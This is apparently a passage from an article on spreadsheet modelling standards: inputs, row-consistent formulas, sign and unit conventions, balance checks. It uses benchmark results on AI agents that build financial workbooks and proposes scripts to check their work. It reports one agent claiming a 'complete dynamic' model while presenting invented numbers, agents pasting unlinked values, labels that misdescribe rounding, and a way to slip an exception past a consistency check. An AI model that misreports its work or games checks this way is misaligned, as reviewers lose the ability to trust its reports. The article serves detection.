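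Smaller breaches are easier to overlook. The same add-in put 0.26 inside a formula for overheads as a share of revenue, although the workbook had an assumptions table. In another workbook, an agent typed the years and months into the timeline headings, so they would no longer match the periods below them if a reviewer changed the model's start date.

The researchers' own harness prompted agents to put constants on an assumptions sheet, calculations on a workings sheet and answers on further sheets. All the models that could use the harness followed this layout. Even so, GPT-5.4 typed plain numbers into 24.7% of its answer cells instead of linking them to the calculations. If a reviewer changed an assumption in such a workbook, the workings might update while the answers, where a manager is most likely to look, stayed the same.

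Across 206 tasks, xAI's Grok 4.20 wrote no formulas in the workbook on 12, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 wrote none on 39. On a hard financing task, Grok stopped after eight tool calls without adding a formula. It then reported a "complete dynamic 30-year integrated model" and presented invented numbers as results. Counting the formulas would have exposed this immediately, but someone who read only the agent's report would have had no reason to doubt it.

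ChatGPT Pro often overwrote the assumptions sheet that came with the task, which created a different problem for reviewers. A reviewer who knows the original sheet then has to check that the new version kept every number. A firm could avoid this manual check by locking the sheet or comparing it automatically with the original.

The tidy layout didn't make the models correct. On one of the simplest tasks, four agents in the researchers' harness included a $100,000 increase in receivables but missed the decrease that offset it, so cash in the second year came out at 1,275 instead of 1,375. Separating inputs from calculations would not have prevented this, but a reviewer could find the missing term if the formula was visible.

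The off-by-one earnings formula from the first section shows this benefit best. Suppose earnings in the last five quarters were 20, 21, 19, 20 and 20. The correct formula adds the last four and gives 80. A formula that starts and ends one quarter too early also gives 80, because the quarter it wrongly includes has the same earnings as the one it leaves out.

If the latest quarter were 26, the correct total would be 86, but the faulty formula would still return 80. If the agent had pasted in 80, the judge could have failed the workbook for hardcoding, but it could not have discovered that the agent had added up the wrong quarters.

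### Does separation put numbers too far from their use?

The strongest objection to separation is that it makes a workbook harder to read. Raffensperger (2001), in *New Guidelines for Spreadsheets*, argues that the layout of inputs, then calculations, then outputs dates from when computers processed batches of punched cards. He thinks this order suited the machine, but people reading a spreadsheet think about the business. He wants each formula close to the cells it depends on, either below them or to their right. When a formula depends on another sheet, Excel's tracing arrows lead only to an icon, so the reader can't see the connection.

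FAST addresses this by placing a link to each ingredient beside the formula, as in the receivables block. Raffensperger rejects this solution as well. He calls a cell that only points to another cell "spurious" and compares it to redundant text that an editor would cut. He cites an estimate that about 2% of spreadsheet cells contain errors. At that rate, a model of 35 cells has less than an even chance of being correct, so he expects models with fewer cells to have fewer mistakes.

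Links add less risk of error than their number suggests. Over ten years, the receivables block needs one link for the rate and ten for revenue. A modeller writes the first revenue link and copies it across the row, so there are effectively only two chances to make a mistake. With an independent 2% risk of error each time, the block would contain a faulty link about 4% of the time, compared with about 20% if all eleven cells could go wrong independently at the same rate. Much the same applies to a program that fills the row in a loop.

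Raffensperger also keeps the part of the rule that matters most for preventing errors, telling writers not to put constants in formulas and to format constants differently from formulas. Under his advice, the small company's 5% would sit in a marked cell just above the interest row, and raising it to 8% would work correctly. He objects to separate blocks and sheets for inputs, and his case is good for a small workbook like his own example. He cut that workbook, which assigns former US presidents to work shifts, from four sheets to two and a half screens.

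His advice gets harder to follow as a model grows. An inflation rate that drives revenue, wages and rent can't sit close to the calculations for all three. He accepts that large workbooks may need separate modules, though he thinks people overuse them. The FAST Standard Organisation shares some of his concern, since it treats a high density of links between sheets as a sign of poor organisation. It also leaves open whether inputs may ever sit on workings sheets.

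Keeping inputs in a fixed place also makes an agent's work easier to check. If the house standards put every input on one sheet, a script can flag any typed number on the other sheets, apart from a short list of permitted constants. If inputs may appear beside any formula, the script has to distinguish legitimate assumptions from pasted results. It can't rely on formatting to do this, because the agent chooses the formatting. A firm could keep inputs on one sheet and still give readers the closeness that Raffensperger wants by using links to show the inputs near the formulas.

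### When pasted values are correct

The agents' pasted values were usually correct, but each is correct for only one set of assumptions, and nobody can tell a correct value from an incorrect one by looking at it. These are reasons to fail the workbook even if the client wants only the answer.

Agents sometimes have understandable reasons to calculate outside the workbook. Claude's web version recalculates workbooks in LibreOffice, and Yen and colleagues found that this setup couldn't handle the circular formulas in a ModelOff task, leaving 1,044 #VALUE! errors in a workbook with 1,782 formulas. The agent then tried to rebuild the model in Python, but the session ended before it finished. Had it succeeded, the results would have been numbers without formulas.

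Removing the loop with a simplifying assumption, as ICAEW suggests, would avoid this problem. Where a calculation does belong outside Excel, the agent could label the pasted block, list the inputs it used and supply the program, so that a reviewer who reads Python could follow the logic and rerun it. The manager who types 3% growth in place of 5% would still see the same results, though, so the block would need a warning beside it that it doesn't update.

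### Experiments with people

Researchers proposed structured spreadsheet design long before agents existed. Ronen, Palley and Lucas, in *Spreadsheet Analysis and Design*, recommended dividing a worksheet into blocks and drawing diagrams of how data flows between them. They hoped this would make errors rarer and less severe, and spreadsheets easier to audit.

Janvrin and Morrison (1996), in *Factors influencing risks and outcomes in end-user development*, ran two field experiments in which some participants used a structured design method to develop complex spreadsheets and others did not. Those who used the method made significantly fewer linking errors, which are mistakes in connecting a value in one part of a workbook to another part or sheet. Gender, experience with the application and how people worked in groups also affected error rates.

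Separating inputs from calculations creates opportunities for linking errors, because every input stored away from where it is used needs a link. The experiments suggest that careful design can reduce these errors. They don't show how much separating inputs contributed to the reduction, because participants adopted a whole method, and fewer linking errors are little evidence of fewer wrong assumptions or less faulty logic.

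MBABench doesn't isolate the effect either, because it compares agents rather than instructions. A better test would run the same agents on the same tasks with and without a rule to separate inputs from calculations, then give reviewers a fixed time to find the errors in each workbook. Even if separation didn't change the number of errors, it might still be worthwhile if reviewers found more of them.

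## One formula across each row

Even when the inputs are in one place, a reviewer still has to read the formulas, and a forecast has one for every row in every period. The DayMonthYear task in MBABench-2.0 requires a company's three financial statements for each of 3,653 days. Over that timeline, a model with 100 rows has 365,300 cells. If the model follows row consistency, meaning that each row repeats one formula unchanged, the reviewer has only 100 formulas to read. The FAST Standard Organisation calls this rule "one of only a few universally accepted principles of good modelling".

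A reviewer can save time by reading only the first cell in a row if they know that the rest of the row uses the same formula. Otherwise, they will miss any change in a later cell.

### A wrong cell in the fourth year

Suppose an agent extends the small company's model to four years. Revenue grows 10% a year from 500, while receivables stay at 12% of revenue and operating costs at 80%. Depreciation, capital spending and the debt repayment don't change. In the fourth-year receivables cell, the agent multiplies 12% by the third year's revenue.

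| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | 550 | 605 | 665.5 |
| Receivables, correct | 60 | 66 | 72.6 | 79.86 |
| Receivables, agent's version | 60 | 66 | 72.6 | 72.6 |

The fourth-year balance sheet balances with either figure:

| Year 4 | Correct | Agent's version |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | 320.24 | 327.50 |
| Receivables | 79.86 | 72.60 |
| Fixed assets | 210.00 | 210.00 |
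| Total assets | 610.10 | 610.10 |
| Debt | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Equity | 590.10 | 590.10 |
| Total debt and equity | 610.10 | 610.10 |

The cash flow statement takes the increase in receivables from the same wrong cell, so cash is too high by the missing 7.26. An attentive reader might notice that receivables stopped growing while revenue kept growing. In a monthly model over ten years, that would mean spotting one repeated value among 120.

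### Comparing formulas instead of values

Say the 12% is in cell B2, revenue is in row 3, receivables are in row 4 and the four years are in columns D to G. Excel normally shows a formula with the addresses of the cells it uses, so a correctly copied formula looks different in every column. Excel's R1C1 notation can instead give a reference as a position relative to the cell that holds the formula. `R[-1]C` means "one row up, same column". A number without brackets is a fixed position, so `R2C2` always means row 2, column 2, which is B2.

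| Year | Cell | Usual notation | R1C1 notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D4 | `=$B$2*D3` | `=R2C2*R[-1]C` |
| 2 | E4 | `=$B$2*E3` | `=R2C2*R[-1]C` |
| 3 | F4 | `=$B$2*F3` | `=R2C2*R[-1]C` |
| 4 | G4 | `=$B$2*F3` | `=R2C2*R[-1]C[-1]` |

The mistake is that the formulas for years 3 and 4 are identical in the usual A1 notation. In R1C1 notation, the wrong cell is the only one in the row with a different formula.

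A script can therefore test a row by checking whether all its formulas have the same R1C1 text. This check requires no knowledge of finance and no reference solution. Python's openpyxl library reads formulas in the usual A1 notation, but it also has a function that works out what a formula would become if copied to another cell. A script of a dozen lines can use it to copy the first year's formula across, compare the result with each cell's contents, and report the mismatch in G4.

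The script can skip rows that contain only typed numbers, because the search for typed numbers outside the input sheet already covers them. It should report any row that mixes formulas and typed numbers, because an agent could also have typed 72.6 into G4. It will raise some false alarms that a reviewer can dismiss quickly. For example, `=$B$2*G3` and `=G3*$B$2` give the same answer but have different text.

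### Flags and short formulas

An agent can pass a row-consistency check by putting an exception inside the formula. If row 1 holds the year numbers, `=IF(G$1=4,72.6,$B$2*G3)` gives the wrong 72.6 in the fourth year, and the agent can copy it across the whole row. Row consistency is only useful alongside rules about what the formula may contain.

Sometimes one year really does differ from the others, such as when the company buys a machine for 40 in the third year. A modeller can handle this with a timing flag, a row that holds 1 in the year of the purchase and 0 in the others, instead of adding 40 to that year's formula. Capital spending in every column is then the usual 30 plus 40 times the flag. The flag row also needs only one formula, which compares each column's year with an input cell holding the year of purchase. If the company delays the purchase, the modeller changes only that input.

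The FAST Standard Organisation wants modellers to use flags for every question of timing, keep the flags on a separate sheet, and put a total beside each flag row. Here the total should be 1. A total of 2 would show that the model includes the machine's purchase twice.

Flags are especially useful on long timelines. In DayMonthYear, the company incurs some costs only from Monday to Friday, so a cost that averages 100 a day over the week must be 140 on each weekday and zero at weekends. Multiplying 140 by a weekday flag gives one formula for all 3,653 days.

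The organisation prefers this multiplication to an IF function that returns an amount or zero. IF ignores errors in the branch it doesn't use, so a broken reference can go unnoticed until an input changes, and the organisation warns that model-auditing software often misses it. Multiplying a broken reference by 0 still gives an error, which appears in every column.

The one formula also has to be readable. FAST limits its length with a rule of thumb and forbids any formula that runs onto a second line. Poeltl and colleagues instead limit nesting. They expect agents to split a formula that nests more than about three functions, using either helper rows or Excel's LET function, which names intermediate results inside a single cell. Helper rows are probably the better choice for an agent's work because they show the result of each step in each period, so a reviewer can see which step goes wrong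 and a script can compare the steps separately.

### The corkscrew

A balance depends on its own past, which makes it harder to fit into one formula per row. The corkscrew solves this by putting each step on its own row. Over four years, the small company's fixed assets look like this:

| Fixed assets | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening balance | | 150 | 165 | 180 | 195 |
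| Plus additions | | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Less depreciation | | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Closing balance | 150 | 165 | 180 | 195 | 210 |

Each opening balance comes from the column to its left, so year 1 would normally need a different formula. Putting the starting 150 in a column before year 1 lets every year use the same one. *BLUEFIN* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of agents on financial spreadsheets. In one task, the agent has to add a debt schedule to a workbook using this layout, with the column for the year of the deal treated as an opening-balance column.

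A modeller could get the same closing balances by summing all movements since the start in a single cell. That formula can also be consistent across the row, but the FAST Standard Organisation rejects it in favour of the corkscrew. MBABench-2.0 also requires a row for each movement, and fails a balance that an agent has compressed into one formula.

A condensed version of the debt schedule in *BLUEFIN* shows what a reader loses without those rows. A loan opens at $9,500 million, a repayment from spare cash reduces it by $1,963 million, and the closing balance is $7,442 million. The other $95 million of the reduction is the loan's scheduled repayment of 1% a year, which the reader has to work out from the terms listed elsewhere.

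With two balances in each column, a formula can easily link to the wrong one. In the small company's first year, 5% interest is 5 on opening debt and 4 on closing debt. The FAST Standard Organisation therefore adds "BEG", for beginning, to the label of every opening balance. With this suffix and live labelling, a reviewer can see which balance the interest formula uses.

### The same column for the same period

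The house standards in MBABench-2.0 share FAST's rule that each period keeps the same column on every sheet. The FAST Standard Organisation accepts that this leaves some columns unused on some sheets. If column G is the fourth year, the fourth-year balance sheet figure should link to column G of the receivables row, and a reviewer can spot a link to the wrong year from the column letter alone.

This alignment also lets the script list every row whose formula refers to another period. In R1C1 notation, a reference to the same period has a `C` with no number after it, even when it points to another sheet, while a reference to an earlier or later period has a number in brackets. Only a few kinds of row, such as opening balances and growth calculations, should be on this list. If the agent had used the previous year's revenue for receivables in all four years, the row would be consistent, but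 it would appear on the list.

Some models need more than one period length. DayMonthYear requires daily statements and a monthly valuation, so its columns can't match on every sheet. For a project with monthly construction followed by quarterly operations, the FAST Standard Organisation tells modellers to make the main timeline span both phases so that they can summarise the monthly figures in it. The rubric by Poeltl and colleagues allows columns to shift where the period length changes.

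### Errors that fill the whole row

The row comparison misses an error that is repeated in every column. Suppose the agent writes the receivables formula as `=$B$2*$D3`. The dollar sign before the D fixes the reference to the first year's revenue, so receivables are 60 in all four years. The R1C1 text is the same in each cell, and a reviewer who checks the first year's value against the company's accounts will find it correct. The mistake shows only in the formula or in the flat row of 60s. MBABench-2.0 puts this mistake, which modellers call wrong anchoring, among its most serious faults because a copied formula then pulls in the wrong data without any visible Excel error.

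Other mistakes of this kind come from misunderstanding the task. If an agent charges 100 on each weekday in DayMonthYear instead of 140, the weekly cost is 500 instead of 700 throughout the ten years. An agent that spreads a yearly cost of 36,500 evenly over twelve months gets 3,041.67 in every month. That row looks more regular than the correct one, in which a cost of 100 a day comes to 3,100 in January and 2,800 in February.

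Row consistency still helps here, because the reviewer has only one formula to compare with the instructions and the agent can fix it once and copy it across. The reviewer still has to make that comparison, since row consistency doesn't show whether the formula follows the instructions.

### When a row has to change

The hardest legitimate case is a forecast that starts from real results. Suppose the small company's first two years are over, and its accounts show receivables of 60 and 68. These are inputs, while receivables for years 3 and 4 are still calculated as 12% of forecast revenue. If all four figures are in one row, the row changes from typed numbers to formulas halfway along, and the script will report it.

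Under the house standards in MBABench-2.0, agents should mark any intentional break in a row's formula and put an A for actual or an E for estimate after the year in each column heading, as in FY2024A and FY2025E. The rubric accepts a distinctive fill colour, a column that marks exceptions, a cell comment or an error-check flag as the mark for a break. FAST is stricter and exempts only temporary code, which the modeller marks by putting the row's label in square brackets and shading the row yellow.

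A script can use the headings to accept a change of formula where the A columns end and the E columns begin, and report a change anywhere else. The marks are weaker evidence, since an agent could mark its own mistake as intentional, so the script should list every marked break for a person to read.

The other answer is to remove the break by giving actual and forecast figures separate rows:

| Receivables | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
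|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 60 | 68 | | |
| Forecast (12% of revenue) | 60 | 66 | 72.6 | 79.86 |
| Flag for actual years | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Used in the model | 60 | 68 | 72.6 | 79.86 |

The last row multiplies the actual figure by the flag and the forecast by one minus the flag, then adds the two. The same formula works in every column. When the third year ends, someone types in the actual figure and changes the input that drives the flag, the last actual year, from 2 to 3. The layout also shows that the 12% assumption would have given 66 for the second year, when the actual figure was 68.

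Keeping one formula across each row requires extra rows, which can triple the length of a long statement. A person might reasonably prefer to mark where the formula changes instead. An agent can add the rows with almost no effort, and the checking script then needs no exceptions.

### What is known about agents

Schnoor said that AI tools change formulas as they go across a forecast but gave no counts, and the benchmarks provide few. MBABench-2.0 includes consistent formulas among its 12 "ultra important" criteria, but Poeltl and colleagues don't report how often agents failed this one. It is worth about 2.5 points out of 100. Their pass rule also allows one violation at this level if the answers are right, so a workbook with inconsistent formulas across a row can still pass.

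They also have a language model judge row consistency, although a script could check most of it. They may have wanted judgement because the criterion covers similar blocks as well as single rows. Since they saved every agent's work as an Excel file, they could run a script to compare the formulas in each row of the roughly 2,000 workbooks and publish a rate of inconsistency for each agent.

Their general description is more favourable to agents than Schnoor's. They report that agents usually deliver live formulas with correctly anchored references, and that agents still build proper corkscrews on even the hardest tasks. They don't list formulas that change along a row among the common failings, which suggests the problem may be less widespread in the newest agents, though this is weak evidence without a count.

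*BLUEFIN* tests agents on 131 tasks, of which 10 involve building a workbook from a written request, 82 modifying an existing workbook and 39 answering questions about a workbook. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the 3,225 grading criteria, and expert reviewers corrected them. The strongest models averaged below 50% and were particularly weak at keeping results correct when inputs changed. Those averages combine many kinds of fault, so they don't show how often agents failed to keep one formula across a row. The paper also dates from May 2026, before several of the models in MBABench-2.0 came out.

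Kundurthy and colleagues test for this weakness by changing an input and checking a particular result. In the debt task, for example, one criterion is that total cash interest in the 2023 financial year reaches $2,065 million when a benchmark interest rate rises from 2.5% to 3.5%. This flex test would expose a typed number in the 2023 column but not one in the 2026 column, which the criterion doesn't cover. A row comparison covers every column, so the two tests work well together.

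BankerToolBench, a benchmark of investment banking tasks, is less likely to provide a rate. Poeltl and colleagues report that each of its 100 tasks has its own rubric, so no single criterion can be counted across all of them.

Human error rates are a useful baseline for agents. Kundurthy and colleagues cite an audit by Powell and others that found 117 errors in 50 spreadsheets in use at organisations, affecting between 0.8% and 1.8% of formula cells. That range covers all kinds of errors, so a fair comparison would need the same kind of audit of agents' workbooks.

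The evidence on formula length is clearer. Poeltl and colleagues found that on tasks rated Medium-Hard or above, agents put their logic into long formulas in single cells instead of using helper rows. Claude Cowork, running Fable 5.1, answered one Hard task correctly with nested IF, SUMIFS and INDEX functions across roughly 150,000 cells. Grok 4.6 wrote one long formula to calculate percentiles even though the workbook already had helper rows. Comparing formulas across each row could show that such a workbook has far fewer distinct formulas than cells, but a reviewer would still need a long time to understand each one.

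Text colour is a poor substitute for comparing the formulas themselves. The house standards reserve green text for links to other sheets and black for calculations, so a change of colour along a row should mean a change of formula. In one workbook from Anthropic's Excel add-in, comparable calculations changed from green to black partway across a row, although none of them linked to another sheet. A reviewer using colour to find formula changes would have stopped at a cell where only the colour had changed.

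## Signs and units

A formula can be identical in every column and refer to the right cells but still give a wrong answer because one of those cells holds a cost with the opposite sign, or an amount on a different scale, from what the formula requires. Excel gives no warning because it treats both as ordinary numbers.

### Two ways to hold a cost

Modellers can enter a cost as a negative number and add it, or enter it as a positive number and subtract it. This is the small company's first year under each convention:

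| | Costs negative | Costs positive |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 500 | 500 |
| Operating costs | −400 | 400 |
| Depreciation | −15 | 15 |
| Interest | −5 | 5 |
| Profit formula | Add all four rows | Revenue minus the other three |
| Profit | 80 | 80 |

When costs are entered as negative numbers, a reader can check the profit by adding up the column, and a cost with the wrong sign stands out. The drawback is that some other formulas need an extra minus sign. For example, operating costs as a share of revenue come out as −80% unless the formula reverses the sign.

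When costs are entered as positive numbers, people can type figures as they appear on an invoice, and ratios need no sign correction. Any negative number on the sheet is unusual and worth checking. But a reader has to open the profit formula to confirm that it subtracts every cost.

Bookkeepers have a third convention, in which debits are positive and credits negative. ICAEW advises against using it in models. Hayes (2020), in *Intro to Financial Modelling part 10*, notes that it would show revenue as a negative figure on the income statement. Her own approach is looser than the Code's single convention. On output sheets she prefers the signs readers expect, and elsewhere whatever is most sensible, as long as each category of items is consistent.

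### When a model mixes the two

Suppose an agent enters operating costs as −400 but writes a profit formula meant for positive costs. The formula calculates 500 − (−400) − 15 − 5, which gives a profit of 880 instead of 80. The error is 800 because the formula adds 400 when it should subtract 400. Closing cash becomes 935 and equity 1,080. The balance sheet still balances, at 1,160 on each side, because the wrong profit goes into both cash and equity.

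Most people would notice a profit larger than revenue. If the agent made the same mistake with the interest of 5, profit would be 90, and a reviewer would have little reason to question it.

Some sign changes are legitimate. When costs are entered as negatives, depreciation is −15 on the income statement and +15 on the cash flow statement, which adds it back. Hayes calls tax calculations a classic place for mistakes. Suppose the small company did pay tax, and its operating costs included 10 of client entertainment that it couldn't deduct. Its taxable profit would be 80 plus 10, or 90. If the workbook holds the entertainment as −10 and the agent adds that figure to 80, it gets a taxable profit of 70.

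The FAST Standard Organisation wants modellers to make every sign change obvious by writing `=-1*A5` instead of `=-A5` (rule 3.04-04). It also suggests putting POS at the end of a label when a row shows an outflow as a positive number.

A script can do part of this review. If agents label each row with its sign convention, as ICAEW recommends, using a fixed list of labels, the script can report any positive number in a row marked as a negative cost. This would catch a cost typed as 400 but miss the 880 profit, where the −400 is correct and the formula is wrong. If the firm requires negative costs everywhere, the script can also report any subtraction in a profit or cash total, since those formulas should only add. This is a reason to choose negative costs for agents' work, even if staff prefer positive ones.

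### Scale and conversion factors

A unit label shows what a number measures and on what scale, such as dollars, thousands of dollars or tonnes. ICAEW warns about multiplying a price per tonne by a quantity in thousands of tonnes. At $200 a tonne, 2.5 thousand tonnes gives 500, which is correct if the revenue row is in thousands of dollars but a thousand times too small if it is in dollars.

Hayes describes a similar mistake from the energy industry. A model holds energy in megawatt hours and price in pence per kilowatt hour, and the modeller wants revenue in pounds. If a plant sells 2,000 megawatt hours at 5 pence per kilowatt hour, multiplying the two numbers gives 10,000, but the revenue is £100,000. The modeller also has to multiply by 1,000 to convert megawatt hours to kilowatt hours and divide by 100 to convert pence to pounds.

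Hayes recommends adding a units column to input and calculation sheets, and converting ingredients to the right units before combining them. She believes having to fill in the column makes a modeller stop and think. This may not apply to agents, which can fill in the whole column after writing the formulas.

Using one scale per sheet removes many unit conversions. The house standards in MBABench-2.0 call for amounts of money in millions of dollars unless the task specifies otherwise, and for a label on any figure in another unit, such as a price per item or a number of employees.

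The standards differ on where to put conversion factors. The FAST Standard Organisation lets modellers type 1,000 directly into a formula when converting dollars to thousands. ICAEW accepts formulas with a typed 12 for months or 24 for hours, but wants a label on any factor a basic user might not recognise, such as 3.28084 for feet in a metre. It recommends a separate sheet for such constants.

There is a good case for having agents make every conversion factor except the most familiar a labelled input. If a formula refers to a cell labelled "kWh per MWh", a reviewer can tell which conversion the agent meant, whereas a bare 1,000 could also mean dollars per thousand dollars.

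### Rates belong to a period

An interest rate is incomplete without its period. Suppose an agent models the small company's first year month by month and applies the 5% annual rate to the debt of 100 every month. The company repays debt only at the end of the year, so the model charges interest of 5 each month and 60 for the year, instead of 5 for the year.

| | Correct | 5% charged monthly |
|---|---|---|
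| Interest for the year | 5 | 60 |
| Profit | 80 | 25 |
| Closing cash | 135 | 80 |
| Total assets | 360 | 305 |
| Total debt and equity | 360 | 305 |

The company is still profitable, the books balance, and the interest row uses one formula throughout. Hayes has often seen the same mistake in quarterly models, where it would make this company's interest 20.

The 12% receivables rate also has a period. It means 12% of a year's revenue, or about 44 days of sales. In a monthly model, applying it to monthly revenue of about 41.67 gives receivables of 5 instead of 60. The label "of revenue" would be true in both models, so the input needs the label "of annual revenue".

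Poeltl and colleagues report that some AI agents paid employees their full monthly salary twice a month when the task specified payment every two weeks. The researchers attribute this to misreading the instructions, but it is also a unit error because the agents treated a monthly amount as an amount per payment.

### Cancelling units along a formula

People can find many of these errors by treating units like numbers in a fraction. They replace each ingredient of a formula with its unit, cancel any unit that appears both above and below the line, and compare what remains with the label on the result. This is the check for one month's interest:

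| Formula | Units | What remains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 5% | $ × 1/year | $ per year | 5 |
| 100 × 5% ÷ 12 | $ × 1/year × year/month | $ per month | 0.42 |

A monthly column should hold dollars per month, so the "per year" left in the first row shows that the formula is missing a conversion. In the energy example, multiplying megawatt hours by pence per kilowatt hour leaves two energy units that don't cancel. Multiplying by 1,000 kilowatt hours per megawatt hour cancels both and leaves pence, which the modeller still has to convert to pounds.

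Amounts can be added or subtracted only if they have the same unit. A formula that adds dollars to thousands of dollars, or to euros, breaks this rule. Hayes also wants labels to show whether amounts include inflation and which year's prices they use. A reviewer can then treat 2019 pounds and 2020 pounds as different units.

A spreadsheet doesn't check units by itself because they aren't part of the numbers. In `=B1*B2`, Excel multiplies the two values and ignores any unit labels in the next column. Number formats don't help either, since they mostly change how a value looks. Excel stores 5% as 0.05, so if an agent's program writes 5 into a cell with a percentage format, the cell shows 500% and formulas use 5.

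A script could do the cancelling if the workbook had a units column and the agent used a fixed list of unit names. It would look up the unit of each cell in a formula and combine the units by the rules above. The links in a FAST calculation block would make this easier, because the FAST Standard Organisation asks modellers to carry the unit label with each link. The script would also need rules for functions such as IF and MAX, and it couldn't interpret a typed 1,000 with no label.

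Some errors would pass even a perfect version of this check. An amount with the wrong sign is still in dollars, and interest on closing debt has the same units as interest on opening debt. Hayes warns about applying a factor for part of a year twice. Doing that with one-twelfth would reduce the small company's annual interest from 5 to 0.42. The check would catch this only if the factor is labelled "years per month", because a factor labelled just "factor" has no unit to cancel.

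Compounding causes a similar problem. In one MBABench-2.0 task, agents used simple interest where the instructions specified the Canadian compound method. Canadian lenders usually quote mortgage rates compounded twice a year, so a 5% annual rate is about 0.412% a month, while dividing by 12 gives 0.417%. Both are monthly rates, so a units check would not catch the error. The benchmark's house standards call for each loan's interest basis to be stated beside the input, where a reviewer can compare it with the loan agreement.

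### How agents did, and how the benchmark grades them

Poeltl and colleagues found that agents usually keep one sign convention and one scale throughout a workbook, often write the convention down, and make scale conversions explicit. The house standards specify both the signs and the scale, so these results don't show what agents would do without instructions.

In the clearest failure, one agent recorded a payment of payroll tax, which an employer pays to the government, as money coming in. If the payment were 30, cash would be 60 too high from that date on. The researchers class the mistake as an implementation error, meaning the instructions were clear but the agent built the model incorrectly. Such errors accounted for 11% of attempts with wrong answers, but that figure also covers mistakes unrelated to signs, such as modelling 45 loan payments instead of 46. The researchers don't name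 the agent or report whether its own checks passed.

MBABench-2.0 compares agents' answers with a reference solution. An answer for a cost or another outflow counts as correct even if its sign is reversed, but for net figures, balances and differences, the sign has to match. So the payroll tax payment would count as correct as either 30 or −30, but the cash balance distorted by the sign error would not. A wrong scale, such as thousands instead of millions, always counts as an error.

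Accepting either sign makes sense when a person reads the answer. Someone who sees "Payroll tax paid: 30" knows that the money went out, and −30 means the same thing. But if the answer is 0.4 instead of 400, the reader may be unable to tell that it is wrong. The tolerance for signs is also fairer to agents, because the house standards require negative costs while other sources often show them as positive.

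This leniency is harder to defend when another formula uses the answer. Suppose a firm's summary workbook reads revenue and operating costs from each agent's answer sheet and subtracts the costs from the revenue. If revenue is 500, an agent that enters costs as 400 produces a margin of 100, and one that enters −400 produces a margin of 900, yet the benchmark would mark both answers correct. It also accepts 5% as either 0.05 or 5. A formula that multiplies the small company's debt of 100 by that rate would give interest of 5 from 0.05 and 500 from 5.

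The categories may also be hard to separate. An increase of 10 in receivables is a difference between two balances, so its sign should matter, but it is also an outflow on the cash flow statement.

The benchmark partly makes up for this with separate criteria for the whole workbook. Consistent signs carry about as much weight as consistent formulas, and the two criteria for consistent units are worth about 1.5 points out of 100 together. An agent can pass the task despite failing the sign criterion, but not if it gives even one answer on the wrong scale.

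The leniency seems right for comparing agents, since it distinguishes wrong numbers from correct ones presented differently. A firm that feeds agents' workbooks into its own files should require the exact sign and scale in every cell those files use.

### What a label can't guarantee

A label records what the author intended, but the formula beside it may do something else. In the monthly interest error, the agent could correctly label the rate "% per year" and the interest "$". A reviewer could find the mistake from these labels, but only by comparing them with the formula. If the agent had wrongly labelled the rate "% per month", the formula would match the label, and only a comparison with the loan agreement would show the error.

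Poeltl and colleagues found labels that contradicted the formulas below them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 often labelled figures as rounded to a cent when only the display was rounded and the formulas kept full precision. In one bond task, such labels appeared above thousands of formulas with no rounding function. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did the same in one harness but described rounding correctly in another. The house standards include "rounded to $0.01mm" as a sample label, so the agents may have copied the wording without applying it. This mistake does little harm, because financial models should keep full precision until the final output, but a wrong label on a rate or a scale could seriously mislead a reviewer.

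Excel's data validation can partly enforce a label by restricting what people can type into a cell. A cost cell could reject positive numbers, for example, and a rate cell could reject anything above 30%. Poeltl and colleagues found that most agents outside the Excel add-ins set up such rules but switched off the error warnings, so the cells accepted any value. A manager could type 400 into a cell meant for negative costs and see no warning.

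A better test of the formula is to work backwards from its result. In the faulty monthly model, dividing the year's interest of 60 by the debt of 100 gives 60%, which doesn't match the 5% input. In the energy example, dividing £10,000 of revenue by 2,000 megawatt hours gives £5 per megawatt hour, but 5 pence per kilowatt hour is £50 per megawatt hour. An agent can add these comparisons as integrity checks, but the interest check has to use the full year's interest. If the agent misunderstood the rate and divided one month's interest by the debt, the check would return 5% and pass.

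## What a balance check can and cannot detect

Several of the errors so far, such as the 21% receivables rate and the profit of 880, left the balance sheet balanced because of how a cash flow statement works. Some algebra shows which errors a balance check can find.

### Why wrong numbers balance

Let C be a company's cash and N everything else it owns. Let D be its debt and E its equity. A small 0 marks an opening balance and a small 1 a closing balance. Cash rises when the company borrows or its equity grows, and falls when it adds to its other assets, so a correct cash flow statement arrives at:

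C₁ = C₀ + (D₁ − D₀) + (E₁ − E₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

For the small company, this is 100 − 20 + 80 − 25 = 135. The 25 is an increase of 10 in receivables and 15 in fixed assets. The statement shows the increase in fixed assets as capital spending of 30 less depreciation of 15.

The balance check calculates total assets minus debt and equity, or C₁ + N₁ − D₁ − E₁. Putting the expression for C₁ into this gives:

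C₀ + D₁ − D₀ + E₁ − E₀ − N₁ + N₀ + N₁ − D₁ − E₁

Each closing balance now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so all three cancel. This leaves C₀ + N₀ − D₀ − E₀, the difference between the two sides of the opening balance sheet. If the opening balance sheet balances, so does the closing one, whatever the company's revenue, costs or interest rate.

The terms cancel only if the cash flow statement uses the same movements as the balance sheet. If an agent leaves a movement out, counts it twice or reverses its sign, the two sides of the balance sheet will differ. So apart from the opening balances, the check tests only whether every balance sheet movement enters the cash flow statement once with the right sign.

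In *Self-Checks In Spreadsheets*, David Colver (2010), a director of the consultancy Operis, says a balance check is useful only if the modeller calculates the parts of the balance sheet independently. He was surprised that some well-known US business schools teach students to calculate one item as whatever makes the two sides agree. *Checks and Controls in Spreadsheets* (O'Beirne, 2009) gives the textbook version of this method, in which owners' equity is total assets less total liabilities. If an agent did this and left capital spending out of the cash flow, equity would come out at 310 instead of 280, but the check would still pass.

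Whether a balance check catches an error also depends on where the cash flow figures come from. Financial Edge Training's *Error Checking* (2022), a set of slides for analysts, recommends building the cash flow statement from the balance sheet, with a line for each change. This makes omissions less likely, but it can also weaken the check. Suppose an agent adds 3 to fixed assets instead of 30. If the cash flow statement takes capital spending from the input cell, cash is 135, total assets are 333 and the check shows a gap of 27. If the statement calculates capital spending from the change in fixed assets, the result is also 3, so cash is 162, both sides total 360 and the check shows no gap.

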